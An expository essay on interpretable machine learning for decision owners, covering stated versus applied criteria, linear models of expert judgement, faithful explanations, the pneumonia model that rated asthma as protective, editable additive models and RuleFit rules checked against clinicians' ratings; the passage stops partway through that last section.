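# Making machine-learned decision criteria inspectable by the people who decide

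## What it means to inspect a decision criterion

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learned models to advise their staff. These programs extract patterns from past cases and return a score, category or recommendation for each new one. The decision owner is the person who makes the final choice and answers for it, such as a loan officer, doctor or caseworker. A decision criterion is a feature of a case, with its weight or threshold, that influences the decision. Researchers in interpretable machine learning look for ways to present a model's criteria in a form that the decision owner can read and check, such as a short list of rules or a curve for each feature. Psychologists have studied the criteria of human experts with a similar aim since the 1950s, and their work still provides some of the most useful evidence.

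Inspecting a decision criterion means comparing three criteria: the stated, the applied and the true. For example, a small firm asks a bank for a loan, and the loan officer says she looks mainly at profits. Profit is her stated criterion. The applied criterion is the one used by the bank's model, which learned from past loans and may put most weight on how long the firm has been a customer. The true criterion is what distinguishes firms that fail from firms that survive, which may mostly be how their assets compare with their debts. If the stated and applied criteria differ, the officer may approve a decision made on grounds she would reject. If the applied and true criteria differ, the model will make systematic errors. If the officer's criterion is wrong and the model's is right, her corrections will make the model worse.

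The last possibility is realistic. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes describes a 1976 experiment in which Libby asked 43 loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers used five financial ratios they had requested. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better.

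Some criteria have no correct version to be compared with, because they express what the decision owner wants. In the 1970s the Denver police proposed a new type of bullet, and both sides of the dispute brought in ballistics experts to argue for one bullet or another. Hammond and Adelman, whose work Dawes recounts, had policymakers name what mattered (stopping an armed person, the risk of serious injury, the risk to bystanders) and had the ballistics experts only rate each bullet on those points. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones, and the city council accepted the bullet those weights selected. The ratings could be checked against data, but only the policymakers could judge whether the weights were right.

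### Why stated criteria need testing

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave reasons to distrust what people say about their own criteria. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people explain such a choice by picking a plausible cause, such as the knit or the weave, from common ideas about why anyone would like a pair of stockings, rather than by remembering how they judged.

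An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, which the same article reports, comes closer to a professional decision. Participants read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether she was attractive, whether she had a superb academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Because different participants saw different versions, the experimenters could calculate each fact's real influence. For ratings of her intelligence, the participants' reports correlated .94 with the real effects (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). The correlation was −.31 for ratings of how likeable she was, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility. Outsiders who had never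 seen the file and guessed what would influence such ratings were about as accurate as the participants.

This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Each correlation is based on five facts, and critics who reanalysed the data found signs that people did have access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

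The best recent counter-evidence comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The average within-person correlation was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 for films. Outsiders who saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than that person did, so the choosers seem to have had some knowledge that the outsiders lacked. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average guess was .44.

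Those were lay people with a tidy list of attributes, who knew from the start that they should attend to how they chose. About half of those in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. They were also expressing preferences, whereas a loan officer predicts an outcome. Nisbett and Wilson cite a review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies in which experts, mostly clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, stated their weights. Every study that allowed the comparison found "serious discrepancies" between stated and fitted weights, though almost all found some correspondence too. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the correspondence to training, because members of these professions are taught explicit rules and remember them.

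A stated criterion can be nearly right or quite wrong, and it is hard to tell which from the outside. In the study by Morris and colleagues, accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits they measured reliably predicted it, including people's own sense of how much insight they had. A confident account of one's reasons is therefore poor evidence that the account is correct, and it has to be checked against the person's actual choices.

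### Linear models of expert judgement

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, made that comparison and also included the true outcome. He used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists of how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists based their ratings on each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings when he multiplied each score by its weight and added the results. He did not use the patients' diagnoses to fit the weights.

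Goldberg then compared both the psychologists' ratings and their models' predictions with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated .31. In 25 of the 29 pairs (86%), the model was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on. The result held for cases that had not been used to fit the models. When he fitted the models on half the patients and tested them on the other half, the models were still more accurate in 86% of the comparisons. When he fitted them on only a tenth, they were more accurate in 72%.

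It seems odd that a copy should beat the original. Goldberg's algebra shows how it can:

- accuracy of the model = G × Rₑ
- accuracy of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. G measures the agreement between that best sum and the judge's own weighted sum. Rₛ measures how closely the judge sticks to her own weights, and C measures any valid insight she has beyond weighting and adding. The averages were .46 for Rₑ, .68 for G, .77 for Rₛ and .08 for C. The model's accuracy is then .68 × .46, or .31. The judge's inconsistency in applying her weights reduces that to 77% of its value, about .24, and her extra insight adds about .05. (The sum is .29 rather than .28 because these are rounded averages.) The psychologists' insight beyond their weights therefore added less accuracy than their inconsistency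 removed.

Averaging across people also removes much of the inconsistency. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists reached .35, and a model of that mean did slightly worse, at .33. Libby's loan officers at first looked like another exception, because 77% of them beat their own models. But when Goldberg rescaled some lopsided financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models beat the officers, so the way features are expressed can determine whether the person or the model does better.

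Dawes's results suggest that the experts contributed mainly by knowing which features to look at and which way each one pointed, and that their particular weights added little. Dawes tested the importance of the weights by building models with random ones, fixing only the sign of each so that it pointed in a sensible direction. On Goldberg's patients the random models averaged .30, practically level with the models of the psychologists, and a model with equal weights reached .34. Equal weights also beat the models of the judges in four other data sets. Dawes gives a medical case from Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features that the same doctors had recorded did.

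Models with quite different criteria can give similar advice and be about equally accurate. If X and Y are unrelated, for example, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate .80, although one gives Y twice the weight of X and the other does the reverse. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model's weights match the true ones. Similarly, a model that reproduces an expert's ratings may not reflect how she actually thought.

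### Readable models and explanations after the fact

When the adviser is a learned model, people can in principle inspect the criteria it applies, because they are in a program. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Vaughan and Wallach describe two common ways of showing them. One is to build an intrinsically interpretable model, in which people can read the actual calculation that produces the output. For example, a scorecard might give a loan applicant two points for each missed payment and one for each recent move, and advise refusal at four points. Vaughan and Wallach cite evidence that simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones on many tasks, including some in healthcare and criminal justice. Researchers caught a pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective because they could read the model in this way.

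The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. For example, a second program might alter an applicant's details slightly, measure how a complex model's score changes, and report that a short credit history counted most against the applicant. LIME, a widely used method, works roughly this way, fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. Vaughan and Wallach warn that such explanations may not reflect what the model did, and that some methods give dissimilar explanations for similar cases.

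Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. If the model rejected an applicant because of her postcode but the letter gives her short employment as the reason, the letter is unfaithful, even if that reason sounds sensible. The shoppers who said they chose their stockings for the knit made the same kind of mistake. US credit rules already require faithfulness in effect. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) quotes the requirement that a lender describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

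*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST IR 8312, includes a similar principle called explanation accuracy: an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the process behind it. The report distinguishes this from decision accuracy, which concerns whether the output is right. An accurate explanation of why a model rejected a sound firm is valuable because it exposes the error. The report also describes a tension with its principle that explanations be meaningful to their recipients, since a complete account may be useless to a layperson and a short one leaves things out.

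A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen, so that about 10% of the firms given a 10% chance of failure do fail. Calibration is useful but easy to overrate. Half the firms in Libby's set went bankrupt, so a model that gave every firm a 50% chance of bankruptcy would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

### Uncertain outcomes and missing data

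The same probability can also rest on very different evidence. Suppose a bank has records of 2,000 firms much like the applicant, and half of them failed. The uncertainty exists because outcomes vary for reasons that the records do not contain, perhaps a lost customer or a lucky contract, and another hundred such firms would leave the figure close to 50%. Now suppose that the applicant farms seaweed and the bank has lent to two seaweed farms, one of which failed. The figure is again 50%, but because the bank has so little data, two more farms could move it to 25% or 75%. Seaweed farms are a data gap, meaning a kind of case that the training data contain rarely, never or only in distorted form.

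A loan officer can set the ordinary firm's interest rate to match a well-measured risk, but for the seaweed farm she has reason to go and look at the business or to disregard the model's number. What counts as chance depends on what the bank records. For example, the loss of a customer counts as chance only until the bank adds a question about customers to its form.

Dawes met people who mistook a limit on how well an outcome can be predicted for a fault in the method. A dean dismissed a formula for selecting graduate students because it correlated only .4 with their later ratings, although the admissions committee's judgements correlated only .2. Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation against the committee's 4%, and asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable. Too little training data has a different effect, as Goldberg's results for a hospital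 sample of 200 patients show. Models fitted to 66 of them beat the psychologists on the remaining patients in 97% of comparisons, but models fitted to 33 did so in only 62%. As a rule of thumb, Dawes wants 15 or 20 cases per feature before trusting fitted weights over equal ones.

More cases do not always help. A bank must grant a loan to learn whether the firm repays it, so even with a million records of approved loans, it has little evidence about the kinds of firm it has always turned away.

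Under Phillips and colleagues' principle of knowledge limits, a system should identify cases that it was not designed or approved for, and cases in which its answers are not reliable, and should withhold judgement on them. In their example, a classifier of bird species receives a picture of an apple and reports that it can find no bird. A low confidence score will not always identify such cases, because a classifier trained only on birds may assign the apple to some species with high confidence.

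### Three tests of understanding

A decision owner may have a faithful, readable model and still not understand it. Broniatowski argues that, for a user, a description of a mechanism is different from a grasp of what its output means. A driver who sees the engine light, for example, needs to know that the car should go to a mechanic, but the fuel-flow reading behind the light may mean nothing to him. Asking people whether they found an explanation clear is not enough to show that they understood it. Vaughan and Wallach want researchers to state what a particular user should be able to do with an explanation, then test by experiment whether the user can do it. Three abilities matter most for inspecting criteria. To illustrate each one, suppose that a model flags any firm whose assets are less than 1.25 times its debts.

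A person who understands a decision criterion can predict its output on a new case. Suppose a firm has assets of $600,000 and debts of $500,000. Its ratio of assets to debts is 1.2, so an officer who understands the rule will expect it to flag the firm before she sees the output.

**Can the person notice when the output is wrong?** Another firm has a ratio of 2 and gets no flag, but its uninsured warehouse burned down last week and the accounts do not show the loss yet. The officer should see that the model's advice no longer fits the firm.

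**Can the person say what change would alter the output?** The flagged firm would no longer be flagged if it paid off $20,000 of debt from outside funds, since 600,000 divided by 480,000 is exactly 1.25. Statements like this are called counterfactual explanations, and Vaughan and Wallach suggest that a refused borrower may prefer them because they point to something she can do.

A person can pass one test and fail another. To predict the output or name a change that would alter it, the officer needs to know only the criterion the model applies. To notice an error, the officer must also know something the model lacks about the firm or the true criterion, and no display of the model's workings can supply that. In one experiment with apartment prices, people who saw a simple model's weights predicted its outputs best, but seeing the weights made people worse at catching its large mistakes. Counterfactuals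 can also mislead, because changing a feature in the rule may not change the real risk. A firm that moves its debts to a sister company, for example, will lose the flag but be no safer than before.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act aims to give similar abilities to the people who oversee high-risk systems, which include most systems that score the creditworthiness of individuals. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limits, interpret the output correctly, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override it or stop the system. The article does not require a particular kind of model or a test of whether overseers can do these things. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to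 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

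## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. The models estimated each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit the patients at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate model was a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums that nobody can read as criteria. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that on one set of patients it reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores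 1.)

The researchers also tried a program that learned if-then rules. Its rules were less accurate than the network but easy to read, and one of them lowered the predicted risk of any patient with a history of asthma. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tended to admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients.

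The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining it without the asthmatics or dropping the asthma feature, but they kept it out of use because they could not see what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might rate pregnancy as safe and recommend sending them home. The project instead used readable models such as logistic regression. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

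### True of the records, wrong for admission

The asthma rule correctly summarised how often patients in the records died after the care they received, but an admitting doctor needs to know how likely a patient is to die if sent home.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 of every 100 asthmatics with pneumonia would die if sent home, that only 8 would die in intensive care, and that 12 of every 100 other patients die. If every asthmatic in the records went to intensive care, a model trained on those records can learn only the death rate of 8 in 100. It will rank asthmatics as the safer group, and a hospital that relies on this ranking will send them home, where 25 of every 100 will die. Treatment is a hidden cause of the asthmatics' lower death rate. They receive more of it because they have asthma, but no feature in the data records it.

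Testing the model on held-out data does not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in that data received the same intensive treatment. The model could even be perfectly calibrated on them. Caruana points out that an insurer could use such a model unchanged, because insurers want to predict deaths under the usual care. The right criterion therefore depends on the decision, and a doctor who reads the asthma rule has to know which decision it will inform.

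### A sum of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia data sets two decades later with a generalized additive model, or GAM. Logistic regression gives age a single weight, so each extra year must add the same amount to the score. A GAM gives age a curve, which can stay flat until 50 and then climb. For the 46 features in the pneumonia data, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + selected pair terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

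Here p is the probability of death, and the left side is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. β₀ is a baseline that every patient shares. Each f is the curve for one feature, and its height at the patient's value is the amount that feature adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. A pair term does the same for two features together, and a reader can view it as a heat map. In the pneumonia model, for example, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among cancer patients it is highest for the youngest.

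With a baseline of −2, a patient whose other terms add up to zero has a probability of death of 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%. If she has asthma and the asthma term is −0.5, her total is −2.5 and her probability falls to about 7.6%. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can set it to zero, which returns her probability to 12%. A doctor who thinks asthma is dangerous can change it to +0.5, which gives about 18%.

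The scale takes some getting used to, because the same −0.5 that takes this patient from 12% to 7.6% would take a patient at 50% down to 38%. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* that even the weights of plain logistic regression are hard to interpret, and that additive models are harder still.

*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes boosting, the procedure that fits the curves, as a round-robin. The program starts with flat curves and takes one feature, say age. It builds a very small decision tree that splits patients by age alone, choosing the splits that best account for the model's remaining errors, and adds a small part of the result to the age curve. Then it does the same for the next feature, and after the last one it begins another round. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the age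 trees add up to a single age curve. When the curves are finished, the program ranks every pair of features by how much of the remaining error the pair could explain. The pneumonia model had 1,035 possible pairs and kept ten.

Caruana and colleagues fitted the model 100 times on different random samples of the patients and used the spread of the results to draw error bars around each curve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the same step in the explainable boosting machine, a later version of the method that averages the curves from such samples to produce its final curves.

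The scores are still ambiguous in one way, because adding 0.3 to every patient's age score and subtracting 0.3 from every patient's asthma score changes no prediction. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to shift each curve until it averages zero over the training data. A score below zero then means lower risk than average, and an editor can delete a curve without raising or lowering the predictions overall.

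### What the curves exposed

The data covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.9% died. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 of them and tested on the other 4,352. They also built models for a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The two opaque methods in the comparison, random forests and LogitBoost, each combine many decision trees.

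| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The differences in accuracy are small, and the readable models lost little or nothing. The comparison includes no neural network, but Caruana says the new model is as accurate as the networks of the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data set. Results from lending are similar. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites tests in which the explainable boosting machine performed comparably to XGBoost, a popular opaque method.

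Some of the additive model's accuracy came from learning the shapes of its curves from the data. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided each continuous feature into ranges, including ten for age. When Caruana and colleagues trained the model on those ranges instead, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a graph. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for patients with a history of chest pain, patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease, and slides by Caruana (2022) also list an obstructed airway. He suspects that these patients, like the asthmatics, got care sooner and more of it. That is plausible, but the 2015 article recommends further investigation before anyone edits those terms in the model. He also believes the old neural network had learned the same patterns, but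 nobody could read the network to check.

Other curves exposed faults in the records. The curve for heart rate was high at both ends and flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, the range of most healthy people. No patient had a recorded rate in that range, because the records used zero for normal or unmeasured rates, which covered 91% of patients. A doctor who saw only the curve might have taken the flat stretch for a finding rather than a gap in the data.

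The pneumonia model had 56 terms, so reading every curve was practical. The readmission model had 4,456, so Caruana and colleagues showed the terms that mattered most for a particular patient. One patient's six largest terms all represented drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy, and together they multiplied the odds of readmission by more than four. A doctor can check such a list against what she knows of the patient, but it won't show her a bad curve that affects only other patients.

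### Editing the curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors and data scientists correct curves without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and drags it, smooths it, sets it to zero or forces it to keep rising. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, overall and for the patients the change affects. It also shows what else those patients have in common, and records every edit so that users can explain or undo it.

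The team, which included Caruana and two physicians, tried the program on the pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero and called this a conservative edit, since asthmatics' risk may well be above average. The model's predicted risk also dropped after age 100, to roughly that of people 30 years younger, so the team gave these patients the same risk as slightly younger ones. This second edit affected 28 patients in their sample, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two who had survived. The program also showed that the edit disproportionately affected women, who live longer.

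A physician on the team edited a second model, which used the records of 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures of 103 to 104°F. The physician flattened the dip, suspecting that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked before they treated these children for sepsis. The physician decided against making the curve for breathing rate a straight line because that would have erased a plateau at moderately fast rates. Asthma and bronchiolitis often cause such rates and seldom call for sepsis treatment.

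Several of the edits raised risk scores because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. That preference is a value judgement, like the Denver policymakers' weights for bullets. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a prostate cancer screening model differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

The formal evaluation involved seven data scientists and no clinicians. The team recruited the participants through the web page of a GAM software library, and each spent about an hour with a model of loan repayment. On seven-point scales, they gave the program average ratings of 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7 for enjoyment. They were volunteers who already worked with such models, and nobody measured whether their edits improved the model.

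Their disagreements are more informative than their ratings. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than applicants with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of repaying it. Two of those five raised the scores anyway. One argued that other features already covered experience, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the overall trend but smoothed small bumps in the curve, believing they reflected chance patterns in the training data. A fourth wanted to ask finance experts first.

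### Twelve doctors read the curves

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether doctors can read such curves. They trained an additive model on records from an American hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would die there, using data from the first 48 hours of each stay. Twelve doctors at the University Hospital in Münster, Germany, watched a ten-minute video and then studied eight of the model's 68 graphs. The researchers had chosen four graphs that fitted medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

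The doctors were right 91% of the time when they read a risk off a graph or found the value that produced a given risk. They then judged yes-or-no statements about each graph's shape, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried less risk than a rate of 30, and were right 83% of the time. A doctor who knew two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would have scored about the same, since guesses would be right half the time. Specialists scored 89% and doctors still in training 78%. The median doctor felt "certain" of understanding a graph, but Hegselmann and colleagues warn that some doctors may overestimate their understanding.

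The curves are staircases with up to 256 steps, and most mistakes in reading off values came from rounding or from looking at the neighbouring step. Graphs of how much a measurement had varied over the 48 hours caused the most trouble. The doctors complained about risks that jumped with tiny changes in the input, heat maps too faint to show a boundary, steps too narrow to find with the cursor and strange scores at extreme values.

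The researchers also asked the doctors whether each graph should stay in the model. The doctors' agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Some kept most of the graphs and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched what they knew. On the three tests of understanding, the doctors could mostly predict what the model would do, but they did not agree on where it was wrong. The asthma error was unusually easy to notice because it involved a single yes-or-no feature with an obviously surprising effect.

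Hegselmann and colleagues had also made the model smaller to keep the review manageable. The additive model with 714 features matched the best neural network on the same task, with an AUC of 0.872 against 0.870, but was too large for anyone to review. The version for the doctors used 34 features and reached an AUC of 0.850.

*BAM* (2026) notes that several recent additive models use neural networks to fit curves of any shape, and that these curves can be hard to interpret. It restricts each curve to a compact formula instead. Doctors may also need something other than a graph when they talk to patients. Berman, Gregoromichelaki and Parai (2025) studied conversations between patients and doctors, and argue that a readable linear model does not automatically explain things the way people do.

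### Rudin and Grote on the price of readability

The researchers in the 1990s gave up some accuracy for a model they could read. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that people must always make this trade. When data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences, she finds little difference between simple and complex methods. In her project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and then correcting the data brought much larger gains.

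She also gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial product that many American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

Rudin also argues that post hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful. If an explanation matched the opaque model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which. An explanation can even match every output and still rely on a different criterion from the model's. If past offences correlate with race, for example, an explanation based on race might reproduce the predictions of a model that never used race.

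Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, shares her doubts about post hoc explanations but questions how much simple models can do in medicine. The first models to equal medical experts at reading images were all deep neural networks, and he thinks a regression or a decision tree is unlikely to replace them. He also finds the distinction between built-in and post hoc explanation unclear. Engineers can take a component that marks the important parts of an image and either build it into the last layers of a network or place it on top, and it is not obvious why only the built-in version should count as part of the model.

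Grote still defends a moderate version of Rudin's position, in which a deep network contains some readable parts. His main example is a network that compares a mammogram with typical images of tumour edges. The network's AUC was about seven points below the 0.91 that radiologists reached on the same task, though Grote adds that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have done. Where readability reduces accuracy, he would generally prefer a model whose workings doctors understand reasonably well and whose performance is stable across hospitals.

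The pneumonia results support Rudin's view for the kind of data she has in mind, in this case 46 named features that doctors already use. They provide no evidence about images, because a doctor could learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains with images. She and Grote mainly disagree about how much of a network must be readable for it to count as interpretable.

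### Equally accurate models with different curves

Even on ordinary tables of data, a readable model is usually one of many that predict about equally well, and their curves can differ. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y were a simple case. Hegselmann and colleagues found a harder one in the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds ratings of a patient's eye opening, speech and movement to give a total. Their model had one curve for the total and one for each rating. If no ratings are missing, adding 0.1 per point to the total's curve and subtracting 0.1 per point from each of the other three leaves every prediction the same. Shifting each curve to average zero does not remove this ambiguity, because the change is in the slopes.

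This matters when a doctor edits the model. The pneumonia data record wheezing as well as asthma. Suppose exactly the same patients have both. A model that gives asthma −0.5 and wheezing 0 would then make the same predictions as one that gives each of them −0.25. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the predicted risk for the patient in the earlier example returns to 12% in the first model but rises only to 9.5% in the second, because the wheezing term still contains half of the mistaken reduction.

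Dropping asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because the new model could shift the entire reduction in predicted risk to wheezing. This is a good reason to follow Caruana's advice to keep such features in the data and edit the finished model.

One data scientist in Wang and colleagues' study routinely trained several models with different settings, then chose among the accurate ones by looking for expected trends. Users will find the resulting model reasonable, but choosing it this way adds no evidence that the trends are real. Conversely, *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) warns that an accurate and transparent additive model may contain patterns that expert knowledge cannot justify.

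The pneumonia records cannot show whether zero is the right score for asthma, because they contain too few asthmatics who went without early and intensive care. An experiment that withheld such care would usually be unethical. Accuracy on the existing records is a poor guide, because a model that correctly stops treating asthma as protective will predict the recorded deaths slightly worse. The edit for patients over 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004, and a harmful edit could easily have lowered it by the same amount.

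Wang and colleagues treat accuracy on such data as secondary and plan to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital, which could show whether it causes too many false alarms. It will be harder to learn whether the higher scores save children, since nobody sees what would have happened to a treated child without treatment. Another check is to have clinicians rate the risk independently, as researchers later did systematically with rules for intensive care. A single clinician's opinion would not be enough, given how much the doctors in Münster disagreed about which graphs to keep.

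## Intensive-care rules compared with clinicians' judgement

The doctors on the pneumonia project caught the asthma rule because it happened to be on a list that someone read. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of check into a procedure. They used intensive-care records to extract 126 rules about the risk of death, and asked 15 clinicians to rate the risk of the patients each rule described. Then they investigated the rules for which the clinicians' ratings differed most from the patients' death rates.

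The records came from 24,508 patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. The model used 17 features that common intensive-care scores also use, including age, heart rate and blood urea, and took the worst value from each patient's first 24 hours.

### From decision trees to rules

The rules came from RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. RuleFit starts with boosting, which also fits the curves of additive models, but here each small tree can split patients by several features. A tree might first separate patients over 75 from the rest, then divide the older group by whether their blood pressure is below 80. The path to one of the resulting groups gives the rule "age over 75 and blood pressure below 80". RuleFit takes a rule from every branching point below the top and from every end, so a tree with five ends yields eight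 rules.

Boosting produces far too many rules to read. RuleFit therefore puts them all into one regression:

log-odds of death = c₀ + c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …

Each r is 1 if the patient meets all the rule's conditions and 0 otherwise, and each c is the rule's weight. The program chooses the weights that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty, λ × (|c₁| + |c₂| + …). This penalty, called the lasso, sets most weights to exactly zero. It especially penalises rules with low coverage, meaning those that apply to a small share of cases, because such a rule needs a large weight to change the overall error much. In the Boston data, the lasso cut about 2,000 candidate rules to 126.

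The lasso can only keep or drop entire rules. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) proposes a method that can also shorten them, so that a simple pattern does not need a long description.

On held-out patients, the 126 rules reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, against 67.3% for a random forest. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the deaths that the model predicted correctly and the survivals that it predicted correctly.)

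### Ranking the rules twice

The 15 clinicians worked in San Francisco and had no access to the death rates. For each rule, a web page showed the typical values and ranges of the patients it covered, next to those of all patients. The clinicians rated how belonging to the group covered by the rule changed a patient's risk, from 1 (highly decreases it) to 5 (highly increases it). They took 41 minutes on average to rate all 126 rules, whereas reviewing 24,508 patients one by one would have been impossible.

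Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules from lowest to highest risk, once by the observed death rate and once by the clinicians' average rating. Their measure of disagreement is the difference:

ΔRank = rank by death rate − rank by clinicians' rating

A negative value means that the clinicians considered the patients more endangered, relative to other groups, than the records did. (The article also gives the subtraction in the opposite order, but its results follow this one.) Three invented rules show how it works:

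| Rule | Deaths | Average rating | Spread of ratings (SD) | Rank by deaths | Rank by rating | ΔRank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: over 80, normal kidneys and breathing | 9% | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B: high blood urea, low blood pressure | 25% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| C: under 50, fully conscious | 4% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The clinicians may seem to underrate B only because they overrate A. The values of ΔRank always add up to zero, so B can get a positive value just because A has moved above it. This effect is smaller with 126 rules, since one misplaced rule can shift each of the others by only one place. Ranks also cannot show whether clinicians overestimate everyone's risk, because adding half a point to every rating would leave the ranks unchanged.

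The real clinicians mostly agreed with the records. When the researchers divided the rules into five groups by average rating, the death rate rose from each group to the next.

### What the largest disagreements revealed

Gennatas and colleagues examined the six most extreme rules in each direction. In the largest disagreement, the clinicians ranked a group 49 places higher in risk than it ranked by death rate.

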